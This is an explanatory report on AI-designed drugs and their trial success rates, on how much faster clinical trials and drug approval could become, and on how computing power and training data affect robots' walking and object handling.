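As of early December 2026, the FDA has not approved any drug designed with AI. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, and the FDA should decide on it in March 2027. It did very well in its trials, but the company that discovered it is reluctant to call it an AI drug. Several other candidates have failed. Overall, drugs from AI companies have passed phase 1 unusually often, but in phase 2, where a drug first has to help patients, they have done about as well as other drugs.

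### Did AI design zasocitinib?

In psoriasis, a misdirected immune response makes patches of skin thick, scaly and itchy. Zasocitinib blocks TYK2, an enzyme that passes on some of the immune signals responsible. The American biotechnology company Nimbus Therapeutics discovered the molecule and sold it to the Japanese drug maker Takeda for $4 billion. BioSpace describes zasocitinib as "designed with AI". Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry*, an interview with a Takeda vice-president, credits "AI-driven design" for how well the drug fits its enzyme.

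An AI-designed drug is usually one whose target or molecule came largely from machine learning, but there is no agreed minimum. Nimbus relied heavily on physics simulations. Its chemists simulated the forces between the atoms of a proposed molecule and those of the enzyme to estimate how tightly the two would bind. These simulations start from physical laws rather than learning from examples, as machine-learning models do. Nimbus also used machine learning, and its chief executive told BioTuesdays that the company had added it by "layering" it into its existing design process.

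Peter Tummino, who runs research at Nimbus, told PharmaVoice in September 2026 that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for zasocitinib, a compound the company identified in 2020. But he had told Pharmaceutical Executive in 2025 that computational chemistry combined with AI had become a powerful tool. A strict definition of an AI-designed drug would probably exclude zasocitinib, while a loose one would include it along with many older drugs, because chemists have used computer simulations for decades.

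AI did not choose zasocitinib's target, TYK2, either. Bristol Myers Squibb has sold another TYK2 drug, Sotyktu, since 2022. IntuitionLabs, a vendor of AI services, traces zasocitinib to physics-based modelling that Nimbus and the software company Schrödinger began around 2016. If the FDA approves zasocitinib in March 2027, it will have taken about 11 years, a couple of years less than the average drug. It probably helped that the chemists didn't have to find a target first.

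### How well zasocitinib works

Takeda compared zasocitinib with a placebo and with apremilast, an older psoriasis pill, in two phase 3 trials, one of which had 1,108 participants (RTTNews). After 16 weeks, about 70 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin (Dermatology Times), compared with 11 to 13 per cent of those on placebo (Takeda). Between 25 and 33 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, and more than 90 per cent of those who responded kept the benefit through week 60 (AJMC, 2026). Previously, only injected drugs had achieved such results. The most common side effects were colds, other infections of the nose and throat, and acne.

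A direct comparison with Sotyktu followed in June 2026. Zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 35 per cent of patients at week 16, against 14 per cent for Sotyktu, and did better on every main and secondary measure, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Takeda's research chief thinks the drug works so well because it is so selective. Takeda says it is more than a million times as selective for TYK2 as for the closely related Janus kinases, enzymes that the body needs for other purposes.

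Simulation can help with selectivity, which depends on small differences between the pockets of similar enzymes. Zasocitinib is therefore good evidence that computing can produce a better molecule for a known target. It can't show whether AI is good at choosing targets, the source of most of the uncertainty in drug development.

### Rentosertib, where AI chose the target too

The label fits rentosertib much better. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years of diagnosis. The drug blocks an enzyme called TNIK.

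*The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story* describes how Insilico's PandaOmics software found the target. The researchers trained its models on biological data from patients with lung fibrosis and on text that included scientific reports and trial results. They stopped the training data at a fixed date, so the software had to predict promising targets from what people knew by then. AI did much of the searching, but the researchers chose the criteria for filtering its suggestions. They favoured kinases (a family of enzymes that small molecules can often block) and targets new enough to allow a patent, which gave them a shortlist that included TNIK.

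A generative model then proposed molecules to fit TNIK. They had to form hydrogen bonds with a particular spot in the enzyme's pocket and fill the pocket's deeper end with a water-repelling part. Insilico went from discovering the target to choosing a drug candidate in about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. In a phase 1 trial of 78 healthy people, the drug was then safe enough to continue testing.

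The phase 2a trial, a small, early form of phase 2, enrolled 71 patients in China. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that the researchers randomly divided them into four roughly equal groups. For 12 weeks, alongside their usual medicines, one group took a placebo and the others took 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. Side effects included liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium. The liver problems need monitoring because the existing drugs for this disease can also harm the liver.

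The encouraging result was in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. It normally falls as the disease advances, and existing drugs only slow the fall. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*.

However, each group had only about 18 people. The trial's report in *Nature Medicine* gives 95 per cent confidence intervals, which show how far an average might be off by chance, of 11 to 186 mL for the 60 mg group and −116 to 76 mL for placebo. These imply a margin of error of roughly 130 mL either way on the difference of about 119 mL, so the true effect could be zero. The 98.4 mL figure also comes from the best of three groups on the drug, and the best result among several small groups is often partly due to luck.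 Twelve weeks is too short to show whether the drug keeps people alive or slows the scarring permanently. The trial mainly tested safety, and its results justify a larger trial but not much confidence that the drug works.

That larger trial began in September 2026. About 320 patients at 47 centres in China are due to receive rentosertib or a placebo for a year. If half of them take the drug, and results vary as much between patients as they did in the first trial, the margin of error will shrink from 130 mL to about 40 mL. Results will probably vary more over a year, but the trial should still detect an effect as large as the first one suggested.

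The trial's main results are expected in October 2029, according to its registry entry, so approval is unlikely before 2030. Because Insilico began looking for a target around 2019, the drug will have taken about 11 years even if everything goes well. We would expect that if AI shortened the search by a couple of years without changing the rest of a 13-year process.

### An asthma antibody, and Isomorphic's wait

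Generate Biomedicines, an American company, has an antibody called GB-0895 in phase 3 for severe asthma. It blocks TSLP, a protein from the lining of the airways that helps set off inflammation. Generate says it "optimized" the antibody with AI to bind TSLP very tightly and last longer in the body. Antibodies are large proteins that have to be injected, but patients would need this one only every six months. The company plans two trials of 786 people each and expects to finish recruiting in the first half of 2028, with main results in late 2028 or early 2029.

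TSLP is also a known target. In 2021 the FDA approved another antibody against it, tezepelumab, which patients usually inject every four weeks. GB-0895 is therefore more likely to work than an asthma drug with an untested target. If it succeeds, people with asthma will need fewer injections. That would be useful, but a much smaller advance than a new way of treating the disease.

Hassabis's own company, Isomorphic Labs, is further behind. In January 2025 he hoped to have its first drugs in trials by the end of that year, and a year later he was aiming for the end of 2026. Even if the company meets that date, it will not know for some years whether its drugs help patients. Isomorphic was founded in 2021, and drug developers typically take about seven years to get from the start of a search to a phase 1 trial, so the delay does not make it slow by industry standards. But the delay does show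 how far the company is from the thousandfold efficiency gain Hassabis has talked about.

Isomorphic's own list of drugs may also understate its influence. LifeSciVC's *Evolving Drug Discovery* (2026) classes Isomorphic as a tool builder, whose models other teams can use, and Nimbus as a drug discovery company. If Isomorphic's software mostly improves other companies' drugs, a count of AI companies' trials will miss much of its influence.

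### The candidates that failed

Verge Genomics used AI to find a drug for ALS, the most common form of motor neurone disease, in which the nerve cells that control muscles die. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the drug, VRG50635, did not get past an early trial. Verge had looked for targets in tissue from people who had the disease, which should be a better guide than mice. The failure suggests that human data don't guarantee a good target, although nearly every other drug for ALS has failed too.

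Recursion, another AI company, tested REC-994 in people with clusters of abnormal blood vessels in the brain. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that its benefit was limited, which contributed to Recursion's decision to restructure its pipeline. BenevolentAI cut 30 per cent of its staff after its leading drug failed. Exscientia stopped work on a cancer drug when a competitor's data suggested that such drugs had little effect. The problem was the drug's target, so a better-designed molecule would not have fixed it.

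Some drugs are dropped before a trial properly tests whether they help patients. Exscientia and the Japanese company Sumitomo designed DSP-1181 for obsessive-compulsive disorder, but dropped it despite its good safety record in phase 1. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* points out that companies often do this for reasons such as competition or a change of strategy, so the decision is weak evidence about the molecule's quality.

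These failures are not surprising, because at average success rates seven out of every eight drugs that enter phase 1 never reach the market. A list of prominent failures would look much the same if AI had made drugs somewhat more likely to succeed, and a list of successes is no better as evidence. A useful test needs the success rate among all AI drugs, including those that get little attention.

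### Success rates by phase

Jayatunga and colleagues made the best-known attempt to calculate that rate. They searched the pipelines of more than 100 "AI-native" biotechnology companies and found 75 drugs that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* explains that their definition was broad, including small molecules, antibodies and other biological drugs, vaccines, old drugs for which AI had suggested a new use, and ordinary molecules aimed at targets that AI had found. By the end of 2023, only a minority of them had finished a trial phase.

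| Phase | AI companies' drugs that succeeded | Plausible range for the true rate | Usual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 (88%) | 68–97% | 40–65% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 (40%) | 12–74% | about 40% |

The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from the counts. Luck is unlikely to explain the phase 1 result. If these drugs had a 65 per cent chance of passing, which is the top of the usual range, 21 or more out of 24 would succeed only about once in 75 tries.

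Ten phase 2 results are too few to show whether AI helps a little, but they are evidence against a very large improvement. If AI had doubled the ordinary success rate from 36 to 72 per cent, the chance of four or fewer successes in ten would be only about 3 per cent. If AI had raised it to 50 per cent, the chance would be 38 per cent, so an improvement of that size could easily go undetected. Such an improvement would mean about 40 per cent more approved drugs from the same number of candidates. Researchers would need about 95 phase 2 results to have a good chance of distinguishing a success rate of 50 per cent from one of 36.

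More recent reviews add little to this. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* (2025) concludes that AI-designed compounds progress through trials at rates similar to conventional ones. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (2026) still relies on the count that ended in 2023. In July 2026, Bilodeau wrote that few AI drugs had reached trials and the advantage in phase 1 might not last into later testing.

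### Why passing phase 1 proves little

Phase 1 trials often use healthy volunteers, who have no disease for the drug to improve, so a harmless pill with no effect would easily pass. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* interprets the high phase 1 success rate as a sign that AI is good at designing molecules that people tolerate well, and the ordinary phase 2 rate as a sign that it can't yet predict whether acting on a target will help patients.

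A higher phase 1 success rate would still give patients more medicines. At the usual success rates, about 50 of every 400 drugs that enter phase 1 are approved. If the share that pass phase 1 rose from 60 to 88 per cent and the later success rates stayed the same, about 73 would be approved, though companies would have to pay for nearly 50 per cent more phase 2 and phase 3 trials.

That estimate assumes that AI caused the high phase 1 rate, but the choice of projects may explain part of it. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Andreas Bender and colleagues, who note that most AI programmes work on well-understood diseases and familiar chemistry, where unpleasant surprises are less likely. Jayatunga's count also includes old drugs with new uses. Many of those had already been through safety tests, which gave them an advantage in phase 1 unrelated to how well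 AI designs molecules. Incentives may matter too, because a small company with one drug and impatient investors has a strong reason to continue to phase 2, whereas a large company with thirty drugs can more easily drop a mediocre one.

The mix of diseases could bias the comparison the other way, because about half of the trials were for cancer, and cancer drugs fail more often than most. The 40 per cent success rate in phase 2 might therefore be slightly better than conventional drugs would have achieved against the same diseases, but ten results are too few to tell.

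A fairer study would match each AI drug with conventional drugs that entered trials at about the same time, for the same disease and with equally well-tested targets. Zasocitinib and Sotyktu are close to such a match, since they treat the same disease through the same enzyme, and one trial tested both. Zasocitinib did much better, but Sotyktu was developed first, and chemists can learn from an earlier drug's weaknesses with or without AI.

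## Could trials and approval be made ten times faster?

Drug companies and regulators could probably make trials and approval up to three times faster for a typical drug. A tenfold gain looks possible only for drugs that work very well against diseases that respond quickly. Paperwork, recruitment and gaps between trials take up much of the time now, and people can shorten all three. The rest is spent waiting to see how a drug affects patients over months or years.

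### Where the time goes

A company first needs permission to test its drug in people. The FDA has 30 days to object, but preparing the application takes much longer. According to Nguyen's *An Express Lane To Clinical Testing?*, an average of more than a year passes between the company's first formal meeting with the agency and its final application. Every hospital in the trial then needs an ethics review, a contract and trained staff. In a December 2025 survey cited in IntuitionLabs' *Clinical Trial Delays*, 55 per cent of trial sites said this start-up stage took five months or longer.

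Recruiting patients typically takes 6 to 24 months, and about 80 per cent of trials miss their original schedule, according to Trial Partners' *How Long Does Enrollment Take?*. These figures on start-up and recruitment come from businesses that sell services to drug companies and have some interest in making the delays look bad.

The length of treatment and follow-up depends on the disease. A psoriasis trial can show clear skin after 16 weeks, while researchers running an osteoporosis trial have to wait years for fractures to occur. When a trial ends, the company checks and analyses the data, discusses them with the regulator and prepares the next trial. After the last trial, it applies for approval, and the FDA normally aims to decide within about ten months.

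Opening trial sites at hospitals, analysing data and reviewing applications are administrative work, while follow-up depends on biology. Recruitment is both, because it depends on contracts and staff but also on how many people have the disease. *Real-time clinical trials may ‘fundamentally transform’ research landscape* reports that Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, estimated in April 2026 that about 45 per cent of the time from the start of phase 1 to the application for approval is "dead time". By the speed-up formula, removing all of it would speed up that part of the process 1.8 times.

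Trials have tended to get longer, even as computers have improved. An older analysis in Applied Clinical Trials found that phase 3 cancer trials took almost five years, a year and a half longer than in 2003–2005. Possible reasons include more complicated trial plans, longer treatment and more patients.

### Do better drugs need shorter trials?

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. He says the average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has significant side effects, so researchers need a huge trial to find out whether it is worth taking. If AI produced much better drugs, smaller trials would be enough.

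The statistics support him. Suppose a trial compares a drug with a placebo in two equal groups. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

patients. Here d is the drug's average benefit divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much results vary between patients. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent limit on false positives, and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations needs about 390 patients per group. An effect of 0.4 needs about 100, because doubling d cuts n to a quarter.

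The trial's length falls by less than its size. If hospitals recruit 20 patients a month and follow each one for a year, the trial of the weaker drug takes 39 months to fill and finishes after 51. The trial of the stronger drug fills in 10 months and finishes after 22, so it needs a quarter of the patients but is only 2.3 times as fast. The trial can't take less than a year, however large the effect, unless doctors can see the benefit sooner.

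Amodei later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that trials of AI-designed drugs might take one year. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replied that Amodei was confusing a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her example is osteoporosis, for which researchers have an unusually good animal test, a rat without ovaries. Its phase 3 trials succeed 84 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent across all diseases. But they typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis drugs are now in late-stage development.

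This is a good reply to what Amodei said in the interview, but the argument in his essay is about how well drugs work, not how often they pass. Suppose 3 per cent of untreated patients suffer a certain fracture over three years. By the equivalent formula for yes-or-no outcomes, a drug that prevents 30 per cent of those fractures needs a trial of about 9,600 people, which is close to the size of real trials. A drug that prevents 90 per cent needs only about 700. If the second drug works immediately, a trial of about 2,100 people could detect the benefit in one year. Osteoporosis trials are therefore slow partly because the drugs are not more effective, as Amodei's essay argues.

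### What a large effect can't shorten

A trial also has to look for harm, which can be rare even when a drug's benefits are large. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000, a trial that gives it to 100 people has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the problem. Researchers would have to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. International guidelines for drugs that people take for years therefore recommend treating about 1,500 people in total, at least 100 of them for a year.

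Some of a drug's harms appear late, and enrolling more people in a trial doesn't make them appear sooner. Regulators can approve a drug early and keep watching for such harms, as they already do with drugs for some serious diseases. Patients then get the drug sooner, but they take on some of the risk that a longer trial would have uncovered.

Slow diseases also limit how short a trial can be. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease can't show a benefit until people in the placebo group start to lose their memory, even if the drug is perfect. Ageing is the hardest case, because a trial of a drug that people had to start taking at 50 would need decades. If a drug halved the death rate of 80-year-olds, a trial could show it within a year or two, because about one in 20 of them dies each year.

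### The Covid vaccines

The best evidence that a trial programme can go ten times faster comes from the Covid vaccines. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus in January 2020, and Britain and the United States authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine that December. New vaccines had often taken ten years or more, and the previous fastest, against mumps, had taken about four.

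Designing the vaccine was a very small part of the work. Moderna, which made a similar one, settled on its design two days after the sequence came out. Moderna's first volunteer received a dose in March, and large phase 3 trials began in July. Companies saved time by overlapping the phases and by manufacturing doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Regulators examined data as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete application.

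Several conditions were unusual. Researchers had worked on messenger RNA for decades, and studies of related coronaviruses had already shown which protein to target and how to hold it in the right shape. The American government committed more than $10 billion, so companies could make doses they might have to throw away. Volunteers were plentiful, and Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 43,500 people in under four months.

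The virus was also spreading fast. The Pfizer vaccine trial produced its result after 170 cases of Covid, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. If infections had been ten times rarer, the trial would have needed ten times as many people or ten times as long to collect as many cases.

Amodei says the COVID vaccines arguably should have been approved in about two months. Two months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, nobody had received a dose in a trial. Two months after the first injection, there were still no results on whether the vaccines protected anyone. Regulators could have approved them sooner, particularly if researchers had deliberately infected volunteers, but approving them in two months would have meant relying mostly on theory.

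### Early markers of success

For diseases that progress slowly, the most effective way to shorten a trial is to measure a surrogate outcome, something such as blood pressure that changes sooner and reliably predicts how patients will eventually do. HIV trials can measure the amount of virus in the blood within weeks, so researchers don't have to wait for people to fall ill.

Surrogates also affect which diseases companies work on. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that the FDA relied on short-term surrogates in about 92 per cent of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumours, and that blood cancers attracted 112 per cent more private investment.

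However, a plausible surrogate can fail to predict whether a drug helps patients. High levels of Lp(a), a particle that carries cholesterol in the blood, are associated with heart disease. Novartis tested pelacarsen, a drug that lowers Lp(a), in a seven-year trial of more than 8,300 people. The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026), published in November, reported that the drug cut Lp(a) by an average of 78 per cent but did not delay heart attacks, strokes and other major problems compared with placebo. If regulators had accepted lower Lp(a) as evidence of benefit, the drug might have been on sale years ago without helping the people taking it.

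AI can search old trials for better markers, but it needs trials that measured both the marker and the final outcome. Competing companies hold much of that data. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get regulators to accept bone density as a surrogate for fractures. She blames the delay on scattered data, poor funding and an opaque approval process, not the science.

### Choosing patients and simulating them

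Hassabis expects AI to help match patients to drugs by their genes, which can make a trial much smaller. Suppose a drug has an effect of 0.4 standard deviations in half of patients and none in the others. In a mixed group the average effect is 0.2, so the trial needs about 780 people. If a genetic test could pick out the half who respond, about 200 would be enough, although hospitals would have to test about 400 to find them. The reduction is larger when fewer patients respond, but researchers have to know who will respond before the trial begins.

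Computer models can also replace part of the control group. A model trained on past patients predicts how each new patient would do on a placebo, and researchers compare that prediction with what happens. If the predictions have a correlation of r with real results, adjusting for them cuts the number of patients needed by a fraction r². A correlation of 0.5 cuts the number by a quarter. Cutting it by nine tenths would require a correlation of about 0.95, far higher than doctors' predictions achieve for most diseases. Dropping the control group is riskier, because an error in the model would look like an effect of the drug.

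A few companies simulate the whole trial. The Danish start-up BioinvestGPT gave Reuters its predictions for several major trials in July 2026, before the results were known. *AI companies run virtual human drug trials* (Beasley, 2026) reports that five of the first six were right, including the failure of a Novartis drug that Novartis's chief executive had expected to earn $5 billion a year. The model wrongly predicted that the sixth drug, pelacarsen, would succeed. Publishing the predictions in advance makes this a fair test, but the sample is small. Someone guessing by coin toss would get at least five out of six right about 11 per cent of the time.

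Even a very accurate simulation would mainly help companies decide which trials not to run, and a promising drug would still go through a human trial of the usual length. Francisco Beca of QuantHealth, another simulation company, told Beasley that human trials will always be necessary.

### What regulators have changed

The FDA has changed a lot since 2025, though the effects of most reforms haven't been measured yet. The clearest saving is in its final review, where the median approval under a priority voucher scheme took 54.5 days instead of about ten months, according to SDD Wiki's *Session XI — Federal Perspectives*. This is more than five times faster, but it saves only about eight months of a drug's development. The agency also chooses which drugs get vouchers, and it may not have the staff to review every drug so quickly.

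In February 2026, Makary and his colleague Vinay Prasad announced that the FDA would normally require one large trial plus supporting evidence, instead of two trials. AJMC expects this to matter most for common diseases, because drugs for cancer and rare diseases often needed only one trial already. Companies usually run the two trials at the same time, as Takeda did with zasocitinib, so dropping one saves more money than time. It also weakens the evidence. If a useless drug has a one in 40 chance of passing each trial, it has a one in 1,600 chance of passing both. Former FDA officials interviewed for *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) were also uneasy about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

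Other reforms deal with the gaps. In April the FDA announced "real-time" trials, in which it sees important results as they come in, so that one phase can follow another with little or no pause. The FDA Law Blog's *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development* objects that experts need some of this time to interpret ambiguous results. Makary's 45 per cent is therefore probably an upper limit on the time companies could save. A separate pilot lets companies submit their applications for first human trials one part at a time, but it has no results yet because the FDA (2026) was taking applicants until the end of October.

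The agency is also relying less on animal studies. *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes draft guidance on using computer models instead to choose the first human dose. This could save months before phase 1, but it wouldn't shorten the trials that follow.

China has cut delays at the start of trials. Since 2019, companies there have been able to begin a trial if the regulator raises no objection within 60 working days. In 2025 the regulator added a 30-working-day route for some innovative drugs. The average review had already fallen to about 50 working days, according to China Daily (2025), so the new route saves roughly four weeks. Hospitals have saved more time. Cisema reports that the average wait between permission and the first patient fell by about four months, to 6.8 months.

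The FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) says that phase 1 trials can take up to two years in the United States but finish in nine months in China. For final approval of cancer drugs between 2020 and 2025, however, the FDA completed its reviews a median of 182 days faster than China's regulator, according to RAPS.

The most ambitious American plan is SURPASS, which the US health department, HHS (2026), launched on 30 September. Over five years, it will pay teams to try out trials that use simulations and continuous analysis and have no separate phases. The programme's manager, Daria Fedyukina, told Owens (2026), in *HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials*, that there was no reason not to aim for a tenfold cut in cost, but she spoke only of cutting time "in half or more". Cheaper trials could still bring patients many more drugs. In Century of Bio's *AI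 Versus Eroom's Law*, the head of a drug company recalls offering a promising candidate to a large firm, which replied that it already had more good drugs than it could afford to test.

### A best case for a typical drug

The table estimates how much time these changes might save in the 13-year example. It uses Makary's figure of 45 per cent for the dead time in the seven years of trials, and an assumed 1.8 years for treatment and follow-up across the three phases. In the best case, nearly all the dead time disappears, every review is as fast as those under the voucher scheme, and drugs work twice as well, so recruitment takes a quarter as long.

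| Part of development | Years now | Years in the best case |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery and animal tests | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Dead time around trials | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| Recruitment | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Treatment and follow-up | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Review | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 13.0 | 3.3 |

In the best case, trials and review become nearly three times faster, and the whole process about four times faster. Treatment and follow-up alone take longer than the 1.3 years that a tenfold gain would allow. Companies could achieve a tenfold gain only by using surrogate endpoints, combining phases or working on diseases that respond to treatment within weeks. People in the industry expect much less than the best case. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Health & biomed*, the chief executive of Novartis expects AI to cut development from 12 years to 8 within a decade.

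### Hassabis's two steps

Hassabis doesn't expect fast trials soon either. On the podcast where he said AGI would unfold "over a decade instead of a century", the host asked him about how long trials take. In Versolexis' transcript, Hassabis answers that his company's complete drug-design engine should be ready in 5 to 10 years, between 2031 and 2036. Once a few dozen AI drugs have been through the whole process, regulators could check the models' predictions against what happened to patients. They might trust the models enough to skip some steps "maybe 10 further years" after the engine is ready, between 2041 and 2046.

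This order is sensible, but regulators would need to see results for failed drugs as well as approved ones. A few dozen approved drugs can't show whether a model would have identified those that harmed people or had no effect. Isomorphic Labs (2026) was still preparing its first drugs for trials when it announced $5 billion of new funding in November.

The two steps don't fit easily into Hassabis's decade. If AGI arrives in 2030, the decade ends in 2040, before regulators would start skipping anything. He also suggests skipping animal tests and some of the slow increases in dose, which come early, so skipping them wouldn't shorten a phase 3 trial. At today's pace of about eight years for trials and review, only drugs that enter trials by 2032 would reach patients by 2040. If trials and review took three years, as in the best case, drugs could enter trials as late as 2037 and still reach patients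 by 2040. The reforms now under way could therefore matter more to his decade than the trust in models he hopes for later.

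## Does more computing power make robots better at physical work?

More computing power makes robots much better at planning and walking, but only somewhat better at handling objects. A robot can practise walking in simulation, and more computing power gives it more practice. Handling depends on friction and touch, which engineers can't simulate accurately, so robots have to learn most of it from scarce recordings of real robots. One of the best humanoids now completes a simple factory task 96 per cent of the time. That is impressive for a robot that learned the task in weeks, but factories usually need a higher success rate.

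### From camera image to motor command

Most industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer programmed, so every part has to arrive in the same place. Newer robots can learn from examples, using a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a verbal instruction into movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on pictures and text from the internet, which can recognise a towel but hasn't been trained to move one.

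They then train it on recordings of people operating robots by remote control. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares this remote control to puppetry in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025). In his example, an operator controls every motion as a robot repeatedly folds a towel, while cameras film the scene and the robot records the position of each motor. In training, the model receives the images from one moment and predicts what the operator made the motors do next. A program compares the prediction with the recording and adjusts the model to reduce the difference.

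Developers also train robots on ordinary videos of people at work, and let them practise in simulation or in the real world. This practice, called reinforcement learning, can teach a robot things that no operator showed it. Developers use the same method to improve language models.

Google DeepMind tested its newest model of this kind, Gemini Robotics 2.5, in Mercedes-Benz factories in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, picked metal brackets out of a bulk bin and put them into containers in the order the production line needed them. Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands while a second model kept track of the whole job, according to *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026). Many humanoids divide the work this way, according to *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

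In a typical system, the planning model works out which bracket comes next and sends the action model an instruction such as "pick up the left-hand bracket". The action model converts the camera images and the instruction into lists of numbers, combines them with the robot's current joint angles, and calculates where each joint should be at every moment for the next second or so. An ordinary control program then adjusts the power to each motor hundreds of times a second so that the joints follow those positions. Before the arm has finished moving, new images arrive and the action model calculates again, so the robot can correct its aim if the bracket shifts.

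More compute allows larger models, which generally plan better. But they also take longer to run, which is a problem when a robot's arm is already moving. Google therefore stresses speed as well as accuracy. Its planning model has to spot moments such as when to stop pouring coffee. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the model was right 91.3 per cent of the time and ran four times as fast as much larger models. Its timing was off by an average of 0.96 seconds, which is enough to overfill a cup.

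### Why skills learned in simulation can fail

Computing power can help a lot with walking. Nvidia trained HOVER, a small model that controls a humanoid's whole body, in a simulator that ran about 10,000 times faster than real time. A year of practice took about 50 minutes on one chip. The model then worked on a real robot without further training, according to *Simulation and Human Mocap*. Engineers often vary the floor's friction and the robot's weight in the simulator so that the real world resembles one of the versions the robot has already practiced in.

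Goldberg agrees that simulation works well for flying, walking and even backflips, but says it is notoriously unreliable for handling objects. The points of contact keep changing as a hand closes around something, materials bend slightly, and friction depends on tiny irregularities in the surface. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

A simple case shows how a realistic simulation can teach the wrong grip. Suppose a robot holds a half-kilogram bracket between two fingers. It keeps hold of the bracket only if

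2μN ≥ mg

where N is the force with which each finger presses, μ is the coefficient of friction and mg is the bracket's weight, about 4.9 newtons. If μ is 0.5 in the simulation, each finger needs to press with at least 4.9 newtons, and a robot that learned to press with 6 has some margin. A film of oil on the real bracket might lower μ to 0.2. The robot would then need 12.3 newtons, and at 6 it would drop the bracket.

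A robot could learn to press with 15 newtons every time, but then it would crush a paper cup. A person feels the object begin to slip and grips harder. More compute would let engineers simulate the robot's fingers in finer detail, but someone would still have to measure how slippery the brackets it grips are, and measure again as the rubber on its fingertips wears down.

### The shortage of robot data

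If robots can't learn handling in simulation, they need real examples. Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. When he wrote in August 2025, the largest reported set of robot recordings was about one year long. He calculated that at that rate of collection, a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would be ready in 100,000 years.

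His first figure is easy to check. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Someone reading 240 words a minute, day and night, would take roughly 90,000 years to read them all. But the comparison is loose because it compares time spent reading with time spent moving. Nobody knows whether a robot needs as many hours of folding and lifting as a language model needs of reading, especially if the robot starts from a model that can already recognize towels.

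The rate of collection has also risen sharply. In November 2025 the American start-up Generalist AI said it had 270,000 hours of recordings of people and robots handling objects, about 31 years' worth, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that pace it would need about 1,700 years to reach Goldberg's 100,000 years of data, or about 11 years if the pace doubled every year.

Collecting a hundred thousand years of recordings would be harder to organise than to pay for. That is about 877 million hours, so if operators earned $20 an hour, their wages would come to about $18 billion, or around 2 per cent of what the world now invests in AI each year. But it would take some 440,000 people working full time for a year, each with a robot or another recording device. They would also have to record a huge variety of tasks and places, since a robot would learn almost nothing from a millionth recording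 of the same towel.

Existing video is plentiful but hard to use. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking, stacking cups and folding laundry. But a flat video doesn't give each finger's exact position in 3D, and computer-vision programs can recover it only approximately.

Goldberg recommends putting robots to work on narrow jobs and recording what they do. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, has collected 22 years of data in four years from machines that sort packages. These machines combine learned models with older engineering methods, such as programs that use geometry to calculate the angle of every joint, and customers in effect pay for the data. Goldberg has a commercial interest in this advice, but the advice also explains why he expects general-purpose robots to arrive eventually and doubts they will come soon. In January,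 in *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), he still saw a massive shortage of data on handling objects.

### What more data has achieved

Several groups have found that robots improve steadily with more training data. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), Fanqi Lin and colleagues at Tsinghua University varied the number of places and objects in the training recordings. Performance in new places improved roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in variety reduced errors by a similar proportion. Extra recordings of the same objects in the same place soon stopped helping. Using these findings, four people recorded enough data in one afternoon for a robot to succeed about 90 per cent of the time at two tasks in new rooms with new objects.

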